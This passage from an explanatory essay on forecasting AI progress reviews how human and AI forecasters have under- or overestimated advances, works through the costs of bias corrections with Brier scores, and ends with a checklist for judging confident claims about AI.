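Some forecasters seem to have adjusted. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected the two mistakes behind his early forecasts, and that his later forecasts were more accurate. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, the FrontierMath forecasts were too low before o3's jump and slightly too high after it.

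Other forecasters still underestimated AI progress in 2026. By May, METR's 80% time horizon had almost reached the level that LEAP's median expert had forecast in April for the end of the year. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September. This is weak evidence that the forecast was too low, because events with a 5% chance do happen. Correcting the forecast with a = 1 would have raised it to 13%, so the outcome favours the corrected forecast over the original by a factor of only 2.5. Alexander also notes that some experts doubt there is a forecasting problem to explain.

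Bold public predictions have tended to err in the other direction, overestimating AI progress. Of the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only the one that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The misses included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. Five hand-picked predictions can't establish a rate, but raising every AI forecast would have made the four misses worse.

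Whether the correction is worth making depends on how likely the old bias is to persist. Suppose a panel says 10%. If it is as biased as before, the true chance is 23%, and if it has fully adjusted, the true chance is 10%. The table shows how much each choice adds to the reader's expected Brier score, compared with using the true chance:

| Reader's forecast | Old bias persists | Panel has adjusted |
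|---|---|---|
| 10% (no correction) | 0.017 | 0 |
| 15% (half correction, a = 0.5) | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 23% (full correction, a = 1) | 0 | 0.017 |

Applying half the correction is never the best choice in hindsight, but its worst result is about a third as bad as the worst result of either alternative, so it is a reasonable default for someone who can't tell whether a panel has already adjusted. The objection is therefore a reason to make a smaller correction and to re-estimate it whenever a new batch of questions settles, but not a reason to leave the forecasts alone.

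### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast general questions about as well as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Institute's benchmark. The Institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

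Contests in which people and machines forecast at the same time give similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament that August. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

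Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the systems leading ForecastBench may be repeating market prices. The forecasts of an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated with those prices at 0.994. Good Judgment has a commercial stake in the answer, but a system that copies a market would have the same confidence as the market and add no information.

Recalibration helps these systems noticeably. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) found that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when the true chance is 85%. Applying the rule with a = 0 and b = 1.73 to the average of ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a bigger gain than the system got from averaging ten runs instead of using one. This correction turns 60% into 67%, which improves the expected score only if events the system puts at 60% happen more than about 63% of the time.

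The superforecasters' answers on the same benchmark also improved most with a b of about 1.7, so they were too cautious on general questions. But they had been far too sure on the XPT's AI questions, where the same correction would have turned a forecast of 9.7% for those results into 2%. A correction based on questions about elections and exchange rates can therefore make forecasts about AI less accurate, whether they come from people or machines.

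There is less evidence on whether an AI system's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. In Alur and colleagues' system, a supervising model looks up facts that the ten runs disagree about, revises the forecast and rates its confidence in the revision. The system keeps only high-confidence revisions and otherwise uses the average. Before recalibration, this lowered the Brier score slightly, from 0.1140 to 0.1125. The improvement may have come from selecting revisions by confidence or from the extra searching alone, and only the scores of the rejected revisions could show which. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) found no consistent link between accuracy and calibration across models, but the models it tested were small and much weaker than current ones.

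Nobody appears to have published a test of whether AI systems' confidence predicts their accuracy on questions specifically about AI. The 5% forecast that Alexander describes suggests these systems can share the human tendency to underestimate progress. If they learned from the same articles and forecasts that people read, their agreement with a human panel adds little evidence.

### A checklist for confident claims about AI

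- Write down what has to happen, by when and who decides. If the claim is too vague for that, its confidence carries no weight as a forecast.
- Ask for a probability or a range. If the speaker gives only a flat "will", use the record of similar statements, which for the State of AI Report's predictions is about one hit in two.
- Find the base rate, or for a quantity the recent trend, before letting the forecast influence you.
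- Look for at least a few dozen of the forecaster's settled answers to similar questions, over a similar time horizon. Without them, give the forecast no more than half weight (b = 0.5) against the base rate. That figure is a judgment, and a forecast for decades ahead deserves less.
- Check which way recent forecasts of the same kind have missed. If they mostly missed in one direction, correct for about half of the past error.
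- When several people agree, ask what each of them knows that the others don't. If they all rely on the same evidence, count them as one.
- Read the reasons. A confident number, such as Dan Mayland's 2% for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, may reflect a question's rules more than what AI can do.
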